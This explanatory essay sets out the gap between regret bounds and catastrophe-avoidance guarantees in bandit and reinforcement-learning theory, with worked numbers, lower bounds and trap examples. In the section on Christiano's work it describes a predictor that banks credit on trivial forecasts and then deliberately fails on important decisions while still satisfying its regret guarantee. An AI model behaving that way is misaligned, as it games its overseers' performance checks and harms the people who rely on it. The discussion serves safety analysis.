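# Misreading regret guarantees as safety guarantees

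## What a regret guarantee says and what a safety guarantee says

A regret guarantee is a theorem that limits how much score a learning algorithm loses while it learns, summed over all its decisions, compared with some better-informed way of acting. A safety guarantee limits the probability that something unacceptable ever happens. Regret became the standard measure for learning under uncertainty after the statistician Herbert Robbins introduced it in 1952, and many algorithms now come with proofs that their regret stays small. Readers who worry about accidents can easily mistake such a proof for a safety guarantee, because a small average loss sounds like a small chance of disaster. Deriving a safety guarantee from a regret guarantee requires an extra assumption about how much a disaster lowers the score, and simple arithmetic shows how large that drop has to be.

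### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. A learner faces K actions, or "arms", whose average rewards it does not know. In each of T rounds, it picks one action and observes only that action's reward. T is called the horizon. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* traces the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who objected to medical trials that kept allocating treatments blindly while evidence about them was coming in. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush commissioned a two-armed slot machine for experiments on human learning. In a medical trial, for example, each action is a treatment, each round is a new patient, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

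In a bandit problem, today's choice doesn't change tomorrow's options, but in a Markov decision process it can. The current state and the learner's action determine the probabilities of each reward and each next state, so an action can earn a high reward now and lead to a worse state. Prescribing an antibiotic is a bandit action as long as one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's. If heavy use breeds resistant bacteria on the ward, the state has changed, and the antibiotic works less well for later patients.

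The environment is the unknown rule that turns actions into observations and rewards. In a bandit it is a list of reward distributions, and in a Markov decision process it is a set of reward and transition probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. A learning algorithm is a policy, and regret compares it with a comparison policy, usually the best one for the true environment.

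### Five quantities called regret

In a bandit, each action a has an average reward μ(a), and the largest of these averages is μ*. The natural comparison policy plays a best action every time, so it earns T·μ* on average over T rounds. Suppose that one treatment cures 70% of patients and another 60%, and that the learner gives the weaker treatment to 100 of 1,000 patients. The comparison policy would cure 700 on average. If the learner's patients are lucky and 705 recover, its realised regret is −5. If only 680 recover, it is 20. The pseudo-regret is 10 in both cases, because it measures only the quality of the choices, and the learner made 100 choices with a gap of 0.1 each.

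Pseudo-regret adds up the gaps between the best action's average reward and the average reward of each action chosen. No gap is below zero, because no action has a higher average than the best one. Pseudo-regret can still differ from run to run, since early luck influences later choices. Its average over runs is the expected regret, which is also the average of realised regret because the luck in individual rewards cancels out.

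Expected regret depends on the environment, which the learner does not know, so a theorem has to cover many environments. Worst-case regret is the largest expected regret over a stated class of them. Bayesian regret is the average expected regret, weighted by a prior, which is a probability distribution over environments. If a learner's expected regret is 100 in one environment and 10,000 in another, its worst-case regret over the pair is 10,000. Its Bayesian regret is only 199 under a prior that gives the second environment a 1% chance, and that figure is only as reliable as the 1% estimate.

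In the table, aₜ and xₜ are the action and reward in round t, an unlabeled Σ sums over the T rounds, and R(ν) is the expected regret in environment ν.

| Quantity | Formula | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Realised regret | T·μ* − Σ xₜ | nothing; one run, luck included |
| Pseudo-regret | T·μ* − Σ μ(aₜ) | the luck in each reward, with the run's choices fixed |
| Expected regret | R(ν) = E[T·μ* − Σ μ(aₜ)] | all runs in one environment |
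| Worst-case regret | the largest R(ν) for ν in a class | all runs in the least favourable environment |
| Bayesian regret | the sum over ν of Q(ν)·R(ν) | runs and environments, with weights from the prior Q |

Textbooks name these quantities differently, which makes theorems harder to compare. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses "realized regret" for what Lattimore and Szepesvári call pseudo-regret. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) defines pseudo-regret as an average over runs, and plain regret as a comparison between the learner and whichever action turned out best on the actual draws. The second comparison is stricter because, in hindsight, some action nearly always looks better than its true average. Random variation in the draws alone generally keeps the expected value of this regret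 at order √T, even where pseudo-regret grows only logarithmically in T.

For a Markov decision process, regret is instead measured against the expected total reward that the best policy would collect from the starting state. The gap of an action is the amount by which it lowers the best expected total still achievable. These gaps are also never negative, and their sum over a run, averaged over runs, is the expected regret. If an action does lasting damage, its gap includes all the expected future loss at the step when the action is taken.

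### A typical theorem and its five choices

Successive Elimination is a standard bandit algorithm. It tries all the remaining actions in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each action's average observed reward. When one action's interval lies wholly below another's, the algorithm drops the lower action for good. Slivkins proves that for every bandit with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm's expected total shortfall over T rounds, compared with always playing a best action, is at most a constant times √(K·T·log T).

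The square root in the bound comes from balancing two sources of regret. An action that is worse than the best by a gap Δ is tried roughly log T/Δ² times before it is eliminated, and each try adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about log T/Δ. For any threshold ε, actions with gaps below ε add at most ε per round, or εT over the horizon, and the others together add at most about K·log T/ε. These two terms are equal when ε is √(K·log T/T), and their sum is then of order √(K·T·log T).

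Five choices sit inside the sentence, and a different choice at any of them gives a different guarantee.

The theorem bounds total regret over all T rounds. The bound is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, so average regret per decision goes to zero as the horizon lengthens, although the total can keep growing. A total within the bound can come from many slightly inferior choices or from a few very bad ones.

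Expected regret is an average over runs. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe two learners, one of which earns more on average but has a reasonable probability of earning less than the other's worst result. A user who is sensitive to risk may prefer the learner with the lower average. They also point out that regret defined as an expectation can't be used with measures of risk, because the averaging has already removed the randomness that those measures assess.

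The regret bound holds for every bandit with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, so it is a worst-case bound over that class. The average rewards can be anything in that range, but each action's rewards must be independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and no action can affect later rounds. Slivkins also proves a bound for the same algorithm that grows only like log T. Its constant contains 1/Δ for each inferior action, where Δ is the gap between that action's average reward and the best action's, so a gap of 0.001 makes the action's term a hundred times larger than a gap of 0.1 does. The size of this second bound therefore depends on the particular bandit's average rewards, which nobody knows in advance.

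Zero regret means doing as well as the comparison policy, however good or bad that policy is. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi discuss a rigged casino in which the owner sets every payoff and the gambler's regret is relative to the best single machine. If all the machines pay badly, the gambler can have low regret and still win little money. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi add that the comparison becomes ambiguous if the owner watches the gambler and sets payoffs in response, because the recorded payoffs are no longer those that a gambler who stayed with one machine would have faced. This ambiguity matters wherever actions affect what happens later.

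Regret measures only what the reward counts. One of Slivkins's examples is a news website that earns a reward of 1 for each click on a headline. A libellous headline that draws a click also earns 1, so a bound on regret in clicks doesn't limit the harm from libel. The bound also depends on the loss range B, the largest difference in score that one decision can make. B is 1 in this example, but if including harm in the score widens the range, the bound grows in proportion to B.

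### The safety guarantee

A catastrophe is an event so bad that even one occurrence is unacceptable. The corresponding guarantee reads:

P(a catastrophe occurs at any point in T decisions) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small number such as 0.01. The statement needs a class of environments, as a regret theorem does. It has no comparison policy and no sum of scores, and good decisions elsewhere in a run cannot make up for the one event that matters.

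In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) build a learning problem around this kind of objective. They use "catastrophe" for irreparable harm of any size, including serious medical errors and the crash of a robotic vehicle. The payoff of a decision is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, rather than the sum that is usual in online learning. This product is the chance of getting through all T decisions without a catastrophe. They therefore ask for subconstant regret, where the total regret itself goes to zero as T grows.

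The probability of avoiding catastrophe over many independent decisions is a product, so small risks at each decision affect it far more than they affect an average. If each of a million decisions carries the same chance of catastrophe, that chance must be about one in 100 million to keep the overall probability of catastrophe at 0.01. If the chance is 0.002 per decision, the probability of getting through all million without a catastrophe is 0.998^1,000,000, which is less than 10^-800.

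A safety guarantee does not imply low regret. A dosing system that gives every patient a harmless but nearly useless dose may never poison anyone. If the best dose scores 0.3 higher on average, the system's regret over a million patients is 300,000.

### Converting regret into a probability of catastrophe

A general result in the other direction follows from Markov's inequality. Let X be a random quantity that is never negative, and let c be a positive number. Runs in which X is at least c contribute at least c times their probability to the average of X, and the other runs contribute at least zero. So E[X] ≥ c·P(X ≥ c), and dividing by c gives P(X ≥ c) ≤ E[X]/c.

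Now let X be pseudo-regret, which meets the condition of never being negative. Realised regret would not do, because lucky runs push it below zero. Suppose that every run containing a catastrophe has a pseudo-regret of at least c. Such runs are then among those with X ≥ c, and it follows that

P(catastrophe) ≤ E[regret]/c.

Consider a learner that makes a million decisions with losses between 0 and 1, a loss being 1 minus the reward. A theorem bounds its expected regret by 2√T, which is 2,000 in total, or 0.002 per decision. The factor 2 is there for round figures, but the growth rate is realistic: no learner can guarantee a slower rate than √T across all bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. The conversion then gives:

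| Least pseudo-regret c in any run with a catastrophe | Bound on P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 (no information) |
| 2,000 | 1 (no information) |
| 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 |

A probability never exceeds 1, so the conversion is informative only when c exceeds 2,000. With a million decisions and gaps of at most 1, pseudo-regret in a bandit cannot exceed 1,000,000, so the best safety level the conversion can give is 0.002, which equals the regret per decision. Guaranteeing a chance of one in a million would require a different method.

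The regret theorem does not give a value for c, so it has to come from knowledge of the environment. In a bandit with losses between 0 and 1, one decision adds at most 1 to pseudo-regret, so if a single bad choice can cause a catastrophe, c is at most 1. It may be much smaller. For example, an action might be as good as the best one except for a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that adds 1 to the loss. Its gap is 0.0001, so a run in which the catastrophe happens on the first try may have a total pseudo-regret of only 0.0001. If the best action sometimes causes catastrophes, c is zero and the conversion gives no guarantee.

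Lasting damage can make c much larger. In a Markov decision process, the learner may enter a trap, a state that permanently cuts it off from near-optimal reward, and the loss then continues through every remaining decision. Each of those decisions can add at most 1 to the loss, so a single action can bring c above 2,000 only if more than 2,000 decisions remain.

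## How much harm a sublinear bound allows, and when

In a bandit with losses between 0 and 1, one failure adds at most 1 to the regret, so a regret bound of 2,000 over a million decisions allows 2,000 failures of the largest possible size. Suppose, for simplicity, that the learner behaves the same way in every run. It could fail once in every 500 decisions, or fail at each of the first 2,000 and choose perfectly after that. In both cases the regret is 2,000, an average of 0.002 per decision. If the decisions are treatments, the learner in the second case harms each of its first 2,000 patients.

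### Bounds that hold at every step

The bound of 2,000 restricts only the total regret at the end, while an anytime bound restricts the total at every time t. If regret never exceeds 2√t, the first 2,000 decisions can contain at most 89 full-size failures. The learner can still fail at each of its first four decisions, because 2√4 is 4, and it can fail 20 times in the first hundred.

| Decisions so far | Most failures under a bound of 2,000 at the end | Most failures under 2√t at every t |
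|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 2,500 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

An anytime bound spreads out early failures but does not prevent a late cluster. A learner that chooses perfectly for the first 998,000 decisions has accumulated no regret, so it can fail at all of the remaining 2,000 without exceeding 2√t at any point.

Standard algorithms tend to lose most heavily at the start. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove that regret grows almost linearly at first, while the learner plays all the actions about equally often, and grows logarithmically only once the learner knows the reward distributions well. Their theorem covers any strategy that always plays the best action at least as often as random choice would. If two actions have normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and averages that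 differ by 0.01, any such strategy must choose the worse action at least 625 times, on average, in the first 2,500 rounds.

Those 625 choices add only about 6 points of regret, and if the gap were 1, the same theorem would not imply any early mistakes. But a severe, rare harm produces a small gap, as with the action described earlier, which matches the best one except for a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. The two actions' rewards look alike until the first catastrophe, so a learner that sees only rewards cannot discover the danger in time to avoid it.

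### Making catastrophe more costly

A designer might respond by assigning catastrophes a far larger loss, so that even one would break the bound. This does not work with standard bounds, because the loss range B multiplies the whole bound, as Hadiji and Stoltz (2020) note in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*. In the running example, the bound becomes 2B√T. A catastrophe that does all its damage in one step costs at most B, so c in the conversion from regret to probability is at most B, and the conversion gives at least

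2B√T / B = 2√T = 2,000.

With B set to a million, the bound rises to two billion, which still allows 2,000 catastrophes. Changing the penalty has mostly rescaled the losses, and the differences between ordinary outcomes are tiny relative to the new range.

A better algorithm or a tighter proof would not remove the problem. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hadiji and Stoltz cite a lower bound by Peter Auer and colleagues, which shows that any algorithm choosing among K actions over T decisions has expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some bandit problem, once T is at least K. If the rewards span a range of B instead, the lower bound is multiplied by B. With two actions and a million decisions, it is about 70B, so even the best possible worst-case bound would allow about 70 catastrophes that each lose B. To rule out even one such one-step catastrophe, as opposed to irreversible harm, total regret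 would have to be below B, which is the kind of demand Plaut and colleagues make when they ask for subconstant regret.

### The bad choices that low regret requires

So far the failures have been ones that a bound permits. Some bad choices are also necessary for low regret. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved this in 1985, and Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the result in its standard form. It applies to "consistent" learners, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every bandit of a given family. For any such learner, as T goes to infinity,

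lim inf R(T)/ln T ≥ Σ (μ* − μₐ)/KL(a, best),

where R(T) is the expected regret over T rounds and the sum runs over the worse actions. KL(a, best) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one reward from action a supplies, on average, that it did not come from the best action's distribution. Each play of action a costs its gap, μ* − μₐ. In the long run, then, the learner must play each worse action about ln T/KL times or more.

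Garivier and colleagues give a short proof that shows where the requirement comes from. They compare two bandits that are identical except for action a. In the first, a is worse than the best action, so a good learner rarely plays it. In the second, a is slightly better than the others, so a good learner must play it nearly always. The learner can tell the two bandits apart only by playing a. Mistaking the second for the first would cause regret proportional to T, so the learner has to keep the probability of that error to roughly 1/T. This takes about ln T units of evidence, and each play of a provides KL units.

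For two normal distributions with variance 1, the divergence is half the square of the gap between their means. With a gap of 1, each play adds 0.5. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the leading term is 13.8/0.5, or about 28 plays of the worse action.

The figure of 28 is illustrative because the theorem describes only the limit of large T. Ren and Zhang prove that one algorithm needs at most about 33 plays here. For a variant that explores less, their bound is roughly 20 plus a remainder that vanishes as T grows, so the true number can be below the leading term. In a simulation by Garivier and colleagues with six actions, whose success rates ran from 0.5% to 5%, a standard algorithm's regret stayed well under the Lai–Robbins line unless the horizon was extremely long. The formula also fails when gaps are very small. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) puts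 the boundary for one common algorithm near √(K·ln T/T), which is about 0.005 here. At a gap of 0.001, the formula gives 28 million plays in a run of one million.

That algorithm, UCB1, makes bad choices less and less often but never stops making them. In each round it adds a bonus of √(2·ln t/n) to each action's average reward, where t is the current round and n is the number of times it has tried the action, and it plays the action with the highest sum. Suppose one action always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. UCB1 tries the second about 28 times in a million rounds, whereas a person would probably give up on it after a few tries. It keeps returning because the bonus of an action it isn't playing grows with ln t. Each further try comes when t has grown by about 65%.

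The minimum number of bad plays is higher still if the learner does not know the reward range. Hadiji and Stoltz show that a learner whose worst-case regret grows like √T for every possible range must play each worse action at least on the order of √T times, instead of ln T. An action that looks bad might occasionally give an enormous reward, and only many trials can rule that out.

If each play of the worse action harms someone, the Lai–Robbins bound sets a minimum number of harmful trials that grows with the horizon. *Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits* (2016) proves a version that holds with high probability as well as in expectation, so few runs escape it. Prior knowledge can remove the requirement, though. Garivier and colleagues note that the bound requires no trials of an action when no distribution in the assumed family would make that action better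 than the current best. For example, if others have already established that no dose above some limit can be the best one, a dosing system that starts with this knowledge has no reason to test those doses and can avoid the harm of doing so.

### Counting mistakes

Regret adds up mistakes of different sizes. An alternative is to count the mistakes above a given size. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) compares the two approaches in Markov decision processes that run in episodes, restarting after a fixed number of steps. The learner makes an ε-mistake in an episode if its policy's expected total reward is more than ε below the best policy's.

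They prove that a regret bound is compatible with infinitely many mistakes, as long as the bound grows without limit. In their construction, a learner follows the best policy until its regret allowance has grown by another ε, then uses that ε on one episode with a policy that is ε worse. With an allowance of 2√t after t episodes and mistakes of size 1, this learner makes about 2,000 mistakes in its first million episodes. By then mistakes are about a thousand episodes apart, and the gap keeps growing, but the mistakes never stop. They write that when treating patients, even an optimal regret bound is compatible with giving infinitely many people the worst possible treatment.

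The construction is artificial, but a second theorem in the same paper shows that any algorithm that keeps expected regret sublinear on every two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 has no finite limit on its ε-mistakes for small ε. The reason is similar to the one behind the Lai–Robbins bound. If a learner has some chance of abandoning an action for good, there is another bandit in which that action is best and the learner's expected regret grows in proportion to T.

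The older counting criterion, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), limits the number of ε-mistakes for one chosen ε in all but a fraction δ of runs, so a PAC algorithm may stay ε/2 below the best policy forever. Dann and colleagues therefore propose uniform-PAC, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of ε-mistakes stays below a polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ) for every ε at once. In those runs, an algorithm whose polynomial grows like 1/ε² converges to the best policy, and its regret grows no faster than about √T. The remaining runs may still go badly enough to make expected regret linear, so this result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

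Their algorithm, UBEV, meets the criterion by changing the exploration bonus. The bonus depends on n, the number of times the learner has tried an action, through ln ln n, and not on how much time has passed, so it doesn't grow while the learner leaves an action alone. Later papers extended the guarantee to larger problems. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) covers environments with a linear structure, and *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) covers a broader class of models.

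Uniform-PAC guarantees that the number of serious mistakes is finite, but the bound can be very large. The smallest problem on which Dann and colleagues tested UBEV has 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps per episode. For this problem, their formula gives a bound of 750,000 episodes with a shortfall of more than 1 point out of a possible 10, before constants and logarithmic factors. UBEV may do much better in practice, but a safety argument based on the theorem has to use the bound.

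The count also doesn't determine when the bad choices occur. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that a uniform-PAC algorithm can still follow a very bad policy at some late episode. They propose a limit on the gap of every choice that shrinks as t grows and, with probability 1 − δ, holds at all times at once. Successive Elimination has this property because it never returns to an action it has dropped, and its limit shrinks roughly like 1/√t. UCB1 and its relatives do not, because they never stop retrying actions. No bandit algorithm can guarantee a faster rate than 1/√t in the worst case, so large gaps remain possible in the early rounds.

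Even this stricter criterion measures a choice's expected shortfall, not the worst outcome that could follow from it. With two actions and δ = 0.01, the limit after a million rounds is still about 0.006, ignoring a constant factor. The action with a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe has a gap of only 0.0001, well within that limit.

### Credit earned on trivial details

In the examples above, the comparison policy was the best one for the true environment, so the learner could never get ahead of it and could fail only as much as the bound allowed. With a weaker comparison policy, a learner can build a lead and then lose it on the decisions that matter most. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes this problem in *Online guarantees and AI control*.

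Christiano considers a system, Predict, that makes a long sequence of predictions. On any sequence, its total score is guaranteed to be close to that of the best strategy a living human could carry out. Nothing else about Predict is known, so a proof has to cover the case where it behaves like an adversary. Suppose it can forecast some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each correct forecast earns it a point, which can offset the point it loses by making a completely wrong prediction when someone relies on it for an important decision.

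Suppose Predict beats the best human strategy by 0.1 points on each of 10,000 trivial predictions, loses to it by a full point on each of the 500 important ones, and otherwise matches it. Predict gains 1,000 points and loses 500, so it finishes 500 points ahead, with a regret of −500. Even a bound of zero regret would allow this record. Markov's inequality does not help either, because it applies only to quantities that are never negative, and regret can be negative.

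Christiano's remedy is to make the comparison class depend on Predict itself. The class could contain every strategy that people could carry out with access to Predict. One such strategy uses Predict's forecasts for the trivial detail and ordinary human judgement for the important decisions. In the example, that strategy scores 500 points more than Predict alone, so a low-regret guarantee against the new class would rule out Predict's record.

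How much this helps depends on the size of the new bound. If Predict could lose no more than 20 points to the best strategy in the class, it could fail at no more than about 20 important decisions. With a bound of 2,000, it could still fail at all 500. According to Christiano, regret in prediction problems normally grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, because the learner can see from each outcome how every predictor would have done. When the learner can judge a strategy only by trying it, regret typically grows in proportion to the size of the class, so the remedy is much weaker. Giving important decisions a higher weight does not solve this, because a weight of 1,000 makes both the range of losses and the standard bound 1,000 times larger.

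Christiano himself calls the approach "unsatisfying". He considers hoarding points very unnatural for a predictor and thinks a good formal model should not have to deal with it. That is a reasonable view of how predictors are likely to behave, but a proof that assumes only the regret bound still has to cover a predictor that hoards points.

### Where the sum is the right measure

Cumulative regret is still a suitable measure when harms are small, additive and reversible, because the total is then what a decision-maker should want to limit. Liu and colleagues give the example of a website that chooses advertisements to collect as many clicks as possible. If the site loses 2,000 clicks out of a million opportunities, its income is the same whether it loses them in the first hour or over a year. Limiting the harm from each choice separately can even distract from reducing the total. Liu and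 colleagues expect algorithms of the UCB type to have lower regret at first than those that eliminate actions, and to fall behind only later, so a site with a short horizon may do better with an algorithm that keeps retrying poor advertisements.

Additivity is the easiest condition to overlook. Dann and colleagues contrast a drug policy that causes a few severe complications with one that causes many minor side effects. The two can have the same regret, but a doctor would not treat them as equal. Alignment researchers call a setting low-stakes when individual losses are small and reversible.

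Some medical decisions come close to meeting the conditions, at least for the patients as a group. One example is an illness where a failed first treatment only delays recovery, and the two treatments cure 70% and 60% of patients, as before. A trial that splits 1,000 patients equally between them loses 50 first-round recoveries on average, compared with giving everyone the better treatment. A learner that gives the weaker treatment to only 100 patients loses 10. The learner has to give some patients the weaker treatment to find out which is better, but the number of first-round recoveries lost is a fair measure of the harm, and a regret bound directly limits its expected value.

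## Irreversible actions and the assumption that rules them out

When a failed treatment only delays recovery, a regret bound of 2,000 allows 2,000 failures. But with a trap, one early mistake lowers the score of every later decision, which can be enough to exceed the bound. A learner that kept its regret sublinear in an environment with traps would therefore have to avoid most of them.

Suppose the best policy receives a reward of 1 at each of a million decisions, all rewards are between 0 and 1, and a trap gives 0 forever. No run can beat the best policy, so regret is never negative and Markov's inequality applies. A learner that enters the trap in the first half of the run has a regret of at least 500,000. If a learner's expected regret were at most 2,000, as in the running example, its probability of entering the trap in that half would be at most 2,000/500,000, or 0.4%. The bound is weaker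 for later entries because fewer decisions remain.

| Trap entered by decision | Least regret in such a run | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.4% |
| 900,000 | 100,000 | 2% |
| 990,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 998,000 | 2,000 | 100% (no information) |

A longer horizon would tighten these limits. With a bound of 2√T over a hundred million decisions, the chance of entering the trap in the first million could be at most about 0.02%. A milder trap that still gives a reward of 0.9 would lose only a tenth as much reward, so each limit would be ten times looser. The bound would still be a real safety guarantee, and it would improve as T grew. But no learner can achieve such a bound across environments with traps unless it has help or prior knowledge.

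### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a learner has two buttons. In world A, pressing the left button first gives a reward of 1 at every decision from then on, and pressing the right button first gives 0, whatever the learner does later. In world B the buttons are swapped. Before the first press, the learner observes the same things in both worlds. Afterwards it knows which world it is in, but it can no longer change its rewards.

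A learner that always presses left has no regret in world A and a regret of 1,000,000 in world B. One that picks a button at random has an expected regret of 500,000 in both. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them.

Suppose the learner also has a third option, waiting, which gives a reward of 0.5 each time and leaves both buttons available. Waiting forever has a regret of 500,000 in both worlds, the same as the expected regret of pressing a button at random. Waiting for a while and then pressing does no better, because every decision before the press earns 0.5, and every decision from the press onwards earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, which also averages 0.5. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of exactly T/2, averaged over the two worlds.

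Expected regret does not distinguish the learner that waits, which never enters the trap, from the learner that presses at random, which enters it in half of all runs. Both have an expected regret of 500,000. If the reward for waiting were 0.4, the waiting learner's expected regret would rise to 600,000, and a designer who wanted the lowest expected regret would choose the learner that presses at random.

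The problem is hard only because the choice is permanent. In an ordinary bandit with the same payoffs, a learner that picks the wrong button loses one point and then switches, so choosing the first button at random loses half a point on average.

The comparison policy arguably has an unfair advantage because it is chosen with knowledge of which button is safe. If it were chosen without that knowledge and the two worlds were equally likely, every learner described above would have zero regret on average, including the one that flips a coin. This change removes the linear regret but doesn't prevent any of the disasters.

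*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of the puzzle "Heaven or Hell". An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the learner can neither ignore it nor risk it. Kosoy concludes that the missing information has to come from prior knowledge, which a designer can write down in advance or a mentor can supply during the run. Most published regret bounds instead rely on assumptions or definitions that rule the puzzle out.

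### Starting again after each episode

One such assumption is that the learner regularly starts over. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) adds up the learner's expected shortfall over episodes of H steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner can lose at most H points each time it falls into a trap, because the next episode begins outside it.

In an environment with S states and A actions, their algorithm's regret over a long enough run of T steps, counted across all episodes, is with high probability at most of order √(H·S·A·T). With H = 10, S = 10, A = 5 and ten million steps, this is about 70,700, ignoring constants and logarithms. One episode can add at most 10 to the regret, so a regret of that size allows about 7,070 episodes out of a million to lose the full 10. If each episode is a drive by a robotic vehicle, and a crash at the start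 loses the full 10, the bound allows about 7,070 crashes.

Those crashes are harmless in a simulator, but on a road a reset means that somebody supplies another vehicle, and the score includes no further penalty for losing the first one. Kosoy objects that episodic guarantees allow numerous fatal mistakes during training, which makes them useless for surgery or for controlling a spacecraft if no simulation is accurate enough to train in. Azar and colleagues list the episodic setting among the limitations of their work.

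Some episodic bounds don't require a physical reset. Kosoy describes a definition of regret in which the comparison policy starts each episode in the state the learner's earlier decisions led to. If the learner enters a trap in the third episode, the comparison policy starts the fourth episode in the same trap and can do no better. A learner can therefore have sublinear regret even if it spends nearly the whole run in a trap.

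Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for this kind of low regret over general enough classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying random actions and even a small risk per decision adds up over time.

### A way back from every state

Other theorems do without resets but assume that the learner can always recover. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difficulty of recovery by the diameter D. The fastest policy for getting from one state to another needs some average number of steps, and D is the largest such average over all pairs of states. If a delivery robot that has slid into a ditch needs 1,000 steps on average to get back to its charging station, even with the best policy, then D is at least 1,000.

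Auer, Jaksch and Ortner's algorithm, UCRL2, has a regret of at most order D·S·√(A·T), ignoring logarithms, in all but a small fraction of runs. The conference version of their *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* explains why D appears. A learner that tries a poor action may land in a bad part of the environment and need about D steps to get out, so it can lose about D points from a single experiment.

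The bound can be too large to mean anything. For S = 10, A = 5, D = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000,

D·S·√(A·T) = 1,000 × 10 × 2,236 ≈ 22.4 million.

With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent cannot lose more than a million points over a million decisions, so a bound of 22.4 million doesn't rule out any possible loss. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the full bound as 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)), where T is the number of decisions. With δ = 0.01, this is about 3.3 billion for a million decisions, and it drops below T only after roughly 20 trillion.

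Better algorithms reduce these numbers, but Jaksch and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(D·S·A·T). With ten states, ten actions and the same D and T, this is about 316,000, up to a constant they do not specify. In their hard cases, the learner repeatedly waits in a state that gives no reward, and leaving takes about D/10 steps. One action gets it out slightly faster, but the learner needs many attempts to find it.

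*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) presents a computationally practical algorithm that attains the best possible order of regret. It replaces the diameter with the "span", which is the difference in long-run total reward between starting in the best state and the worst. The algorithm still needs an environment without traps. Its theorem covers "weakly communicating" environments, where all states are reachable from one another except those that the learner eventually leaves for good under any policy.

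Regret theorems like the one for UCRL2 assume that catastrophe can't happen. An environment with a trap has an infinite diameter, because no policy leads out of the trap. The UCRL2 theorem doesn't apply there, so it provides no evidence that the algorithm avoids traps.

UCRL2 needs no estimate of D to run, so a user can deploy it where the premise is false. It would behave badly there because it follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. At each stage, it follows the best policy for the most rewarding environment consistent with its data. It assigns the highest possible reward to states it has never visited. In the two-button problem, UCRL2 would soon learn that waiting yields a reward of only 0.5 and would press a button because doing so might yield 1.

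In a non-communicating Markov decision process, some states have no route between them. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, relax the premise only for states that the learner can never enter. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid picture, but no sequence of play produces it from a complete wall. UCRL2 can keep trying to reach such states and suffer linear regret, which their algorithm avoids. They still assume that the starting state is reachable from every state the learner can enter, which excludes traps.

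Harm can be irreversible even when the diameter is finite. Suppose a system manages an intensive-care bed, and the state describes the current patient. If a patient dies, another soon arrives, and the system can return to any state it was in before. The diameter is small and the theorem applies, although the death is permanent. D measures how quickly the learner can get back to good rewards, so it does not account for harm that the state description leaves out.

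### Scoring the comparison policy on the learner's own path

A third way to obtain small regret bounds is to change the inputs used to evaluate the comparison policy. External regret, the usual measure in online learning, evaluates that policy on the inputs that the learner's actions produced, whereas policy regret uses the inputs that the policy's own actions would have produced.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduce policy regret because the two measures come apart when the environment reacts to the learner. Let ℓₜ be the loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far. Let x₁, …, xₜ be the learner's actions, and let y be a single action that the comparison policy repeats. Then

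external regret = the largest value, over y, of E[Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)]

policy regret = the largest value, over y, of E[Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)] − Σ ℓₜ(y, …, y).

In the first formula, the comparison policy changes only the current action and keeps the learner's history. The formula therefore leaves out the later effects of the policy's own choices and any benefit from avoiding the learner's earlier mistakes. If past actions don't affect the environment, the two formulas agree.

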